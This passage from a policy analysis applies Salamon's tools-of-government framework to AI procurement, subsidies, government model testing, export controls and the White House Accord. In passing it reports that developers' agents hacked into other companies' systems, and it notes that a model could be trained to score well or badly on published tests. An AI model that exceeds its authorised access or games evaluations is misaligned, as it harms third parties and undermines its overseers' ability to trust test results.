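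- employees bought cheap subscriptions with a city payment card, because the price was below the threshold for a formal review;
- they used free online services such as ChatGPT;
- companies, foundations or universities donated tools;
- a city joined a contract that another government had already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

City officials had set the price thresholds assuming that expensive purchases are the risky ones. That assumption works reasonably well for office furniture but badly for a free transcription tool that may collect residents' private information. One city discovered that an employee was using such a tool. An IT director there said his department often learned of small purchases only after another department had made them.

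The formal route had weaknesses too. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a system, so some employees found problems only when it was too late to negotiate. Others did not know what to ask vendors, and one team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers.

Three of the seven cities responded by creating a separate AI review outside the purchasing process, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Another city sent every arrangement with an outside company, including donations, through central review. These fixes suggest that a purchasing rule needs to apply whenever a government uses a tool, whatever it costs.

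The sample is small and leans towards large cities, and federal agencies have more staff and different rules. OMB's instructions set no minimum price, so on paper they avoid the cities' most obvious gap. But they exempt AI that contractors use incidentally for administrative work, and models that agencies get under a free open-source licence. For those models, agencies should only carry out their own checks. An agency also has to know about a cheap subscription before it can apply the principles to it.

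### Placing purchasing rules on the four dimensions

Salamon rated contracting as medium on all four dimensions. The conditions under Executive Order 14319 mostly fit that rating, but the exclusion of Anthropic looks much more like regulation.

| | Coerciveness | Directness | Automaticity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions under Executive Order 14319 | medium | medium | medium | medium |
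| Exclusion of Anthropic | high | medium | medium | low |

The order's conditions fall at the lower end of medium coerciveness because a vendor can decline the contract, just as a university can decline a conditional grant. The exclusion restricts what third parties may use. A contractor cannot pay a fee to keep using Claude in its Pentagon work, and Anthropic cannot sell it for that purpose at any price.

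The order and the exclusion both rate medium on directness. Under the order, agencies decide whether a model complies, but vendors supply the evidence. Under the exclusion, the department removes Claude from its own systems and relies on thousands of contractors to find it in theirs and remove it.

Both use existing purchasing offices and contract rules, which makes them more automatic than the EU's new AI Office. Salamon rated contracting no higher because it also depends on a working market, and that reservation applies to frontier AI. The field has only a few capable suppliers, so an agency that rejects one has less choice and a weaker position in its next negotiation.

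An agency's budget shows the price of a contract but usually not the cost of the conditions attached to it. If a neutrality rule leads one vendor to withdraw and another to charge more, the agency's accounts show only the higher price. The cost of excluding Anthropic is even less visible because most of it falls on the company and on contractors that have to replace its products.

The framework predicts that the order will have moderate results and that the exclusion, like regulation, will be effective but hard to manage. The Pentagon can probably remove Claude from its supply chain, but contractors are unsure what the clause covers, which is an early sign of the management problem.

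### What Salamon's exclusion of internal tools leaves out

Salamon classed the government's own purchases as "internal" tools, like hiring and budgeting, and left them out of his analysis. That is sensible for routine supplies such as paper and office chairs, but it misses several important questions when a government uses its purchases to change an industry.

With a purchasing condition of this kind, the agency wants a good model at a reasonable price and the government wants developers to behave differently. These aims can conflict. According to National Law Review, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Removing those models may serve the Pentagon's aim of controlling how it uses AI but leave its staff with worse tools, at least for a time. A fair assessment would treat the condition as both purchasing and regulation, counting the loss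 of a supplier as well as the change in the industry.

Purchasing also seems to need less public justification when it is treated as an internal matter. Governments need some freedom to choose their own supplies, and legislators do not vote on every software licence. Executive Order 14319 became binding instructions for agencies in 141 days without a vote in Congress. The order gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. If a developer changes its commercial model to satisfy the order, ordinary customers will get a product that federal officials shaped, though nobody consulted them or their representatives.

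These rules are easy for an administration to make and to undo. A developer may not want to retrain a model to meet instructions that expire in December 2027 and that the next president could reverse sooner. Changing the system prompt is quicker and less risky. Purchasing rules can be issued quickly because they are informal, but that informality also limits how deeply they change a product.

Salamon also assumes that the government's main difficulty in contracting is finding out whether a contractor is doing its job. Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not allow, and Henderson stressed that openness in dissent. Better monitoring would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the product should do.

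## Public computing, research grants and tax exemptions as subsidies

A government that subsidises AI spends money or gives up tax so that someone else will do more of something, whereas a government that buys a model gets a product to use. AI subsidies usually aim to increase computing capacity, widen access to it, or increase research on safety. A programme can serve one of these aims without serving the others. For example, a tax exemption that attracts a data centre does not give university researchers time on its machines or pay anyone to check what companies train there.

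### More capacity: Virginia's tax exemption

Virginia has more data centres than any other American state, and it exempts them from sales tax on servers, routers, cooling equipment and backup generators. The exemption also covers the replacements they buy every few years. To qualify, an operator must sign an agreement with a state agency to invest a minimum amount and create a minimum number of jobs, but the conditions don't cover what the computers run.

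In the 2025 fiscal year, 56 companies reported saving $1.94 billion in state and local tax, up from $1.29 billion the year before, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They also reported investing $48.6 billion and adding 1,610 jobs. The state did not check these figures independently, and by law it cannot publish anything that would identify a company. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia group that criticises the exemption, cites state auditors' finding that five companies received 82% of the benefit.

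Virginia measures the results of its server tax exemption in jobs and tax revenue. These figures do not show how much AI capacity the state got for the tax it gave up, because an exempt server may train a frontier model or store photographs.

Other states have similar schemes. Smith and Bonilla Muñiz (2026), in *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks*, reported that Indiana has waived $825 million in data centre taxes since 2019, nearly three quarters of it for Amazon, and that most of its exemptions last 25 to 50 years. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) found that an exemption for data centres in three urban counties had saved companies $42.4 million, or $800,000 for each of the 53 permanent jobs they reported adding.

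### Wider access: NAIRR and CalCompute

Few university researchers can afford the computing that frontier developers use. In January 2023, a task force set up under an act of Congress proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would provide shared computing, data and training. That is about $433 million a year, less than a quarter of what Virginia and its localities gave up in tax exemptions for data centres in 2025.

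The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and about two dozen companies and non-profits. Researchers and teachers at American institutions submit proposals, and successful applicants get time on a public supercomputer or credits with a commercial provider instead of cash. Companies donated much of the capacity, with Nvidia pledging $30 million in computing and support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot had supported several hundred projects by late 2025, but this count doesn't measure how many of the researchers would otherwise have lacked the computing they needed.

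California's SB 53, best known for its disclosure duties, also creates a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The act requires a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It includes no budget for building the cluster, and even the planning depends on legislators appropriating money for it.

### More safety work: the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and keeping them under human control. It started with about £15 million from the British government, foreign research bodies, charities and companies, including Amazon and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million to work on problems the institute had listed, and some could also get free cloud computing.

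By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the institute had announced a first round of 60 projects in eight countries. Research like this takes years to prove useful, so the main result so far is the list of projects. Developers help fund work that may expose weaknesses in their own models, but they do not hire the researchers, whereas in Illinois they will hire their own auditors.

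### Additionality

A subsidy achieves something only if it leads to work that would not have happened anyway, a property that economists call additionality. A grant has this property when it lets a mathematician move into alignment research, but not when it covers the salary of someone who already had the money to do the same work. Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a recipient would have done without the subsidy.

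Suppose a state waives $10 million in sales tax for each of ten data centres, and each brings in $3 million in other state taxes. The state collects $30 million. Whether it gains from the exemption depends on how many of the ten would have come without it, since each of those would have brought in the full $13 million.

| Data centres that came because of the exemption | Revenue with the exemption | Revenue without it | Effect on the state |
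|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 million | $0 | gains $30 million |
| 8 | $30 million | $26 million | gains $4 million |
| 5 | $30 million | $65 million | loses $35 million |
| 0 | $30 million | $130 million | loses $100 million |

In this example, the exemption pays for itself only if at least eight of the ten data centres depended on it.

Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programmes for the state's legislature, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment would not have come without the exemption. In November 2026 it cut its assumption to about 50%, based on a statistical analysis of data centre exemptions across the country, according to Heckt, in *JLARC*. The earlier figure had always been generous compared with JLARC's assumption for business incentives in general, which is that most of the jobs and investment would have come anyway.

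Using the new assumption, JLARC estimated that the exemption cost the state an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025 and attracted activity that generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes. *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026) takes its headline from the ratio of these figures. That ratio makes the exemption look worse than it was, because half of the $811.5 million is tax on data centres that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, so Virginia could never have collected it. The state lost the other half, about $406 million a year, and gained $179 million, which left it about $226 million a year worse off. This result depends on how much of the activity the exemption attracted. If the share was 90%, as JLARC previously assumed, and tax revenue rose in proportion, the same calculation would give a gain of about $240 million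 a year.

The exemption can cost the state money while counties gain, so the calculation also depends on whether local taxes are included. JLARC's estimate leaves them out, and Loudoun County alone reported $1.2 billion in property tax revenue from data centres, 39% of its budget. The tax department's model includes local taxes and predicts $5.35 billion in revenue over five years from companies that saved $3.23 billion in 2024 and 2025. Even if only half the activity depended on the exemption, Virginia and its localities together would gain about $1.1 billion. That figure is probably too high, because the model treats existing jobs as ones the exemption helped to save.

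A tax break that draws a data centre to Virginia instead of Ohio is additional for Virginia but does not increase American AI capacity. At least 38 states offer tax incentives for data centres, so much of the investment each state subsidises might otherwise have gone to another state.

### Why a capacity subsidy can work against a safety rule

Safety rules add to the cost of developing a frontier model, while capacity subsidies reduce it. If servers are cheaper, developers can train more models or larger ones, and the regulator has more to supervise with the same staff. An exemption from Virginia's 5.3% sales tax saves a company $53 million on $1 billion of servers, far more than the maximum fine of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

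The tax exemption probably has a modest direct effect on models. It lets a company buy about 5% more equipment for the same money, whereas exempt purchases in Virginia grew by 53% between 2024 and 2025. If the exemption only moves a data centre across a state border, it does not speed up AI development. The subsidy conflicts more with safety rules the more effectively it achieves its aim.

Political dependence may matter more. A county that gets 39% of its budget from one industry has a strong reason to resist rules that would slow that industry. Radio IQ's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026) reported that Delegate Joe McNamara wondered at a legislative meeting in October 2026 whether regulating data centres aggressively would do more harm than good. He was talking about facilities that use a lot of water and power, but legislators could make the same argument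 against rules for the models inside them.

A government can reduce the conflict by attaching safety conditions to the subsidy. Virginia could, for example, exempt servers used for frontier training only if the developer has had an outside audit. The state would then have to find out what the servers are used for, which its present scheme does not require.

### How a grant and an exemption appear in a budget

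By Salamon's count, the United States federal government gave up $602 billion through tax expenditures in 1999, more than twice the $286 billion it spent on grants. The two tools can be compared closely in Virginia, which uses both custom grants (negotiated with a single company) and the data centre exemption to attract business. Legislators would encounter the two very differently even if each cost $100 million a year.

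| | Custom grant | Data centre exemption |
|---|---|---|
| How the cost appears | as spending | as an estimate of tax not collected |
| What determines the cost | an award that the legislature approves | how much equipment companies buy |
| Recipient | named | hidden by law |
| Budget decision | legislators must provide the money | none needed before the exemption expires in 2035 |
| Regular review | JLARC's yearly spending report | the same report, and one from the tax department every two years |

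On paper, officials review the tax exemption at least as often as the grant, but if legislators do nothing, the exemption continues and the grant lapses.

How a state collects information also affects its estimates of what an exemption costs. In 2016, Virginia officials expected the exemption to cost $56.6 million in 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute. Later estimates ranged from $80 million to $100 million a year. After the state required all participating companies to report their purchases, the estimate for 2024 was more than $1 billion, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025). That was more than the entire $750 million grant Virginia had promised Amazon for a new headquarters. The grant had attracted national attention, and its public terms require Amazon to create 37,850 jobs with average salaries of at least $150,000 to get the full amount, which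 Virginia will pay in instalments until 2043.

Estimates of the exemption's cost still differ. JLARC's estimate excludes the local share of the tax, which the companies' reports include. Cardinal News (2026) cited a third figure, $1.6 billion, from the state's annual financial report.

Virginia's tax exemption for data centres became much harder to defend once its cost was public. Senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, tried to end it in 2026, and the dispute delayed the state budget into the summer. Legislators kept the exemption but added a tax on data centres' energy use, capped at $1.2 billion over two years. State finance staff expected the exemption to cost $2.65 billion over the same period, according to figures in Virginia Business, so the new tax could recover up to 45% of that cost. In October, Lucas said she still lacked enough information to recommend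 changes to tax policy.

### How rarely federal grants carry AI conditions

Governments can use grants to influence how recipients use AI, but American agencies have seldom done so. In 2023, the Department of Housing and Urban Development gave local housing officials money for security measures such as cameras. Some officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants and gathered evidence for evictions. The department said they had broken no rules, because the grant's terms did not mention such uses. It banned automated surveillance in later grants, but agencies can rarely add conditions to money they have already awarded.

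In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) examined whether other agencies had planned further ahead. A NOFO, or notice of funding opportunity, sets out what an agency will fund and on what terms. They collected 40,514 notices published between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the federal grants website, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the notices for 13 terms, such as "machine learning", and read the 633 that matched. In 407 of these, AI was part of what the agency wanted to fund or encourage.

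| What the notice did | Number |
|---|---|
| Funded research on AI | 124 |
| Suggested AI as a way to reach some other goal | 109 |
| Funded education or training in AI | 108 |
| Funded the creation or use of an AI tool | 60 |
| Encouraged work with AI companies | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2%, set criteria or restrictions specifically for AI. One required grantees to hand over prototypes for a third-party audit. Another, from the Library of Congress, banned the use of generative AI to produce teaching materials. Yet 25 notices dealt with fields such as policing, education and health care, where federal purchasing rules could require extra checks on similar systems.

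The sample is missing the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the country's basic research, probably because they publish notices on their own sites. Bateyko and Levy also left out general rules on matters like data management unless the agency applied them to AI. Some grants can sensibly go without AI rules, since a project that uses machine learning to sort photographs of protected fish needs little oversight. But the White House's budget office exempted grants from its AI risk rules under both President Biden and President Trump, so the lack of rules seems to be a policy choice as well as an oversight. An agency that buys a chatbot for itself has to ask the vendor for documents, but it will probably ask for nothing about the AI if it gives a city the money to buy the same chatbot.

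### Federal money as a threat to states

The Trump administration has used funding conditions more forcefully against states that regulate AI. A December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42 billion federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. The order also directed other agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing such a law, or agreeing not to enforce one it already has.

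A state can refuse these terms and keep its law, so the order bans nothing by itself. How coercive it is depends on how badly the state needs the money, and two Supreme Court rulings roughly mark the limit. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, which put less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget at risk. *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's federal funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, because a state could lose more than 10% of its budget.

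Broadband money is closer in size to the funds in the highway case, but the order has other legal weaknesses. The court has said that conditions should be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the grant. A chatbot company's safety reports have little connection to rural internet access. The power to attach conditions also belongs to Congress, so agencies need authority for them from the law that created each programme.

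The threat did not stop the states that matter most for frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, and California enacted its rules for auditors in September. Other states may have softened or dropped bills to protect their funding, but that would be harder to detect.

### Placing grants and tax exemptions on the four dimensions

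The AI subsidies mostly match the ratings Salamon gave to grants and tax expenditures.

| | Coerciveness | Directness | Automaticity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and public computing | medium | low | medium | high |
| Virginia's data centre exemption | low | medium | high | medium |

Grants have medium coerciveness because governments can attach conditions to them, but the federal notices suggest that AI grants usually fall at the low end. The order against the states shows how coercive grants can be when the recipient depends on the money and the condition reaches beyond the funded project. Virginia's exemption is less coercive than either, since a company that declines to sign the agreement pays the same tax as other businesses.

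Grants are indirect because universities and other outsiders do the work. NAIRR is slightly more direct when it offers time on a public supercomputer. With the exemption, the state deals with the companies itself but leaves the building and operating to them.

Virginia's exemption is highly automatic in Salamon's sense because it runs through the existing sales tax. Grants are less automatic because, although they rely on existing universities and research networks, someone has to read the proposals and choose among them. Cash grants appear in a budget as spending, but the computing credits that Nvidia and Microsoft donated to NAIRR do not, so NAIRR is less visible than an ordinary grant. Virginia's exemption was close to invisible before companies had to report their purchases, and its visibility is now medium.

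These ratings suggest that an exemption will be easier to run than a grant but less effective. JLARC's comparison of Virginia's incentives gives some support, finding that grants often produced the greatest returns in jobs and tax revenue. However, while most completed grant projects met their investment goals, only slightly more than a quarter met their job goals. Virginia can reduce or recover a grant when a company falls short, and it usually pays custom grants only as the company reaches agreed milestones. A data centre's tax saving, by contrast, grows with every server it buys, regardless of how many people it employs beyond the minimum in its agreement.

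## Voluntary testing agreements and the White House Accord

The United States pays universities and other outsiders for safety research, but it also tests frontier models with its own staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. No law requires developers to provide their models, so the tests depend on agreements that companies can decline to sign. However, the Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models within hours in June 2026, which makes it less clear how voluntary the agreements are.

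### What the testing agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's priorities, and concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. Meta had not joined, however, and in late June *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still urging it to do so.

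CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks an ordinary model to attack a computer network may learn only that it refuses. Without the safeguards, the tester can see what a criminal would get from the model after bypassing its refusals. Some testing can take place in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

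NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no passing score or power to delay a release. If testers find that a new model can break into a power company's systems, the developer can fix the problem, release the model anyway or do something in between. To stop the release, the government would need a legal power from outside the agreements.

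The public usually learns little about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, CAISI published some evaluations anyway but then stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders can therefore count the evaluations but usually cannot tell whether an evaluation led a developer to change a model.

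### The June 2026 order on early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which adds a second voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
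2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A hospital network or a bank could then use the model to find and fix its own security weaknesses before attackers get access to it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help build a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if large developers stay out, the threshold is too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

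CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the framework's text more than a month after finalising it in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

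Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible because developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners. Early access to a powerful model could be a commercial advantage, so a company that is refused access should be able to find out why.

### The export control directive against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, sending Anthropic a letter that suspended access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), Anthropic had widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, that week, while only selected customers could use Mythos itself.

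The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

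Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Greenberg Traurig also called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The letter cited national security authorities, but Anthropic's statement did not name a statute. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive technology. The department's rules also count releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which would explain why the ban applied to Anthropic's staff.

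It is less clear that these rules fit a model that customers use over the internet, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer receives only answers. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The 2018 act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency actions, so a company that challenges a decision in court could lose weeks of sales before getting a ruling.

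The government lifted the directive in two stages. On 26 June, it allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos again. On 30 June, it withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the two models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and releases for these and "future models".

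### How voluntary is cooperation with such a power in the background?

The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. Another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, so the directive was compatible with the order. The administration promised not to create a licensing system through the voluntary framework, but it kept an older one that could have a similar effect.

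A developer can take that power into account without being threatened. Suppose a suspension would cost it $200 million, and cooperating with the government would cut the chance of one from 10% to 5%. Cooperation would then be worth $10 million, possibly far more than it costs to lend CAISI a model and some engineers' time. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its contracts gives developers another reason to avoid a dispute with the government.

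Events since June fit this reasoning but do not prove it. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. OpenAI may also have had its own security reasons for a slow release.

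Some evidence points the other way. All five companies with testing agreements made them before the directive, and Meta was able to stay out until at least late June. Developers also benefit from the tests, because the government has classified knowledge about attackers that developers lack. An agreement also gives little protection, since Anthropic already had one when the letter arrived.

Export controls can help the government get companies to sign testing agreements, but they may also make the tests less informative. A company that supplies a model without safeguards gives the department that controls exports strong evidence for restricting that model. The company may therefore keep its agreement but allow less testing time or share fewer internal results.

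### What the White House Accord commits companies to

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, the White House sought broader promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories therefore differ from the five companies with testing agreements, which include Microsoft but not Nvidia.

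The document is one page long and describes four layers of control:

- the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls;
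- an independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

The audit is supposed to go further than Illinois's compliance check by assessing whether the safeguards work as intended. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The Accord leaves standards to future meetings between the companies, and each company can choose an auditor with a lenient definition of "working".

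The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Some of the promises would become enforceable if a large developer copied them into its safety framework under California's SB 53, but the developer can leave them out.

Most of the known follow-up has been administrative. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks. The government also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In early November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies carry out the Accord. Without audit reports or a monitoring plan, the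 public cannot tell whether a company that signed has built all four layers.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The Accord has two predecessors old enough for researchers to have checked compliance. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing, security and research on risks. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

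OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The scoring relied on public evidence, and firms have good reasons to keep security details private, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but outsiders could not verify that it had kept its promise.

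At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. Publishing a framework is the easiest of these promises to check, and twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had done so by late 2025.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) then scored those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

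The companies never promised to meet standards from other industries, so these scores do not measure broken promises. The two studies also cover different companies and commitments, so they cannot show whether compliance has improved. Both suggest that a specific promise to publish something by a set date gets better results than a general promise to manage risk well. The Accord consists mostly of general promises, and its clearest one, to use an outside auditor, has no deadline as strict as the one in Illinois's law.

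### Placing the agreements on the four dimensions

The ratings depend on whether one counts the powers that the government holds outside the agreements.

| | Coerciveness | Directness | Automaticity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, as written | low | high | low | medium |
| Testing agreements, with background powers | medium | high | low | low |
| Accord, as written | low | low | medium | low |
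| Accord, with background powers | low to medium | low | medium | low |

As written, a testing agreement does not restrict a developer, who can refuse to sign and can ignore the results. Refusing may have consequences when the government can also impose export controls, so the coerciveness rating rises to medium. It is not high because Meta could still decline. The directive itself was highly coercive because Anthropic could not keep serving foreign customers by paying a fee. The Accord is less closely tied to these powers, and no company is publicly known to have lost anything by refusing to sign it.

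Government employees carry out the tests, which makes the testing agreements the most direct of the tools considered here. The Accord leaves all the work to companies and the auditors they choose. The agreements have low automaticity because testing needs a specialist body, while the Accord relies on existing company boards and a small market for audits. CAISI's funding appears in the federal budget, but developers' costs and classified work are harder to see. Visibility is lower still if the background powers are counted, because the cost of a suspension falls on the developer and its customers.

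Salamon's framework predicts that the tests' high directness will make them more effective and easier to manage, and that their low coerciveness will make them less effective. The predictions about effectiveness are almost impossible to check because the results are unpublished. The prediction about management has been mostly wrong so far, largely because the government has not given its testers the staff or stable leadership that direct work requires.

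### The staff and skills that government testing needs

A useful evaluation needs several kinds of expert. Machine-learning engineers have to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, since a clumsy test can make the model look safer than it is. Security researchers have to judge whether an attack the model proposes would work, and biologists and chemists have to do the same for biological and chemical weapons. Many of these experts also need security clearances, and frontier developers are trying to hire the same people.

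Testing agents takes even more labour. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step it took. There is no standard process for this yet.

CAISSI has $10 million a year for all this, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

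The centre's leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre on an acting basis. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff, or an industry with allies in the White House, could influence its findings, and outsiders would find this hard to notice while the results stay unpublished.

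## The six cases side by side

Most of the instruments in the six cases get the same ratings as the older tools they resemble. Each rating in the table is for the AI instrument. Where Salamon rated the closest tool on his list differently, his rating follows in brackets.

| Instrument | Closest tool on Salamon's list | Coerciveness | Directness | Automaticity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
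| EU AI Act | social regulation | high | medium | low | low |
| California's SB 53 | labelling requirements | medium | medium | medium | low |
| New York's RAISE Act | labelling requirements | medium | medium | low (medium) | low |
| Illinois's audits under SB 315 | social regulation | high | low (medium) | medium (low) | low |
| Conditions under Executive Order 14319 | contracting | medium | medium | medium | medium |
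| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | contracting | high (medium) | medium | medium | low (medium) |
| Research grants and public computing | grants | medium | low | medium | high |
| Virginia's data centre exemption | tax expenditures | low | medium | high | medium |
| Testing agreements, as written | public information campaigns | low | high | low | medium |
| White House Accord, as written | none | low | low | medium | low |

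Nine of the instruments have a counterpart in Salamon's table, which gives 36 pairs of ratings, and 31 pairs agree. This agreement supports the framework less strongly than it appears to, because the scales have only three levels and anyone who rates a law with Salamon's table at hand will tend towards his ratings. The five disagreements are more informative.

RAISE is less automatic than a labelling rule because New York is setting up a special office to run it. Illinois left the checking to private auditors instead of hiring inspectors, so its mandate is less direct than ordinary social regulation and relies more on a market. The exclusion of Anthropic differs from contracting because the Pentagon used a purchasing power to restrict what other companies may use, and because most of the cost falls outside the Pentagon's own budget.

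Illinois combined a mandate with a private audit market, and the Pentagon combined a contract with a prohibition. Salamon warned that programmes often combine tools. When they do, his ratings for single tools are a poor guide, and the combination needs its own rating.

The testing agreements have the same ratings as a public information campaign, such as one about the dangers of smoking. The match is misleading because officials use the agreements to collect information from companies, and they publish little of it. Salamon's list has no entry for a tool whose main purpose is to inform the government, although Christopher Hood's older scheme separates finding out about society from changing it. The ratings also stop matching if the government's power to suspend a model counts as part of the arrangement.

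### How much a refusal would cost

Two instruments with the same coerciveness rating can put very different amounts of pressure on a developer. A company that cares only about money will adopt a safety measure if

C < p × F + K + S

where C is the cost of the measure, F is the penalty for refusing, p is the chance that the government catches the company and imposes the penalty, K is the profit the company expects to lose on contracts, and S is the subsidy it expects to forgo.

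Under the AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million. If the chance of enforcement is 10%, the expected cost of refusing is $60 million. If nothing else affected the decision, the company would adopt a measure that costs $30 million and refuse one that costs $90 million.

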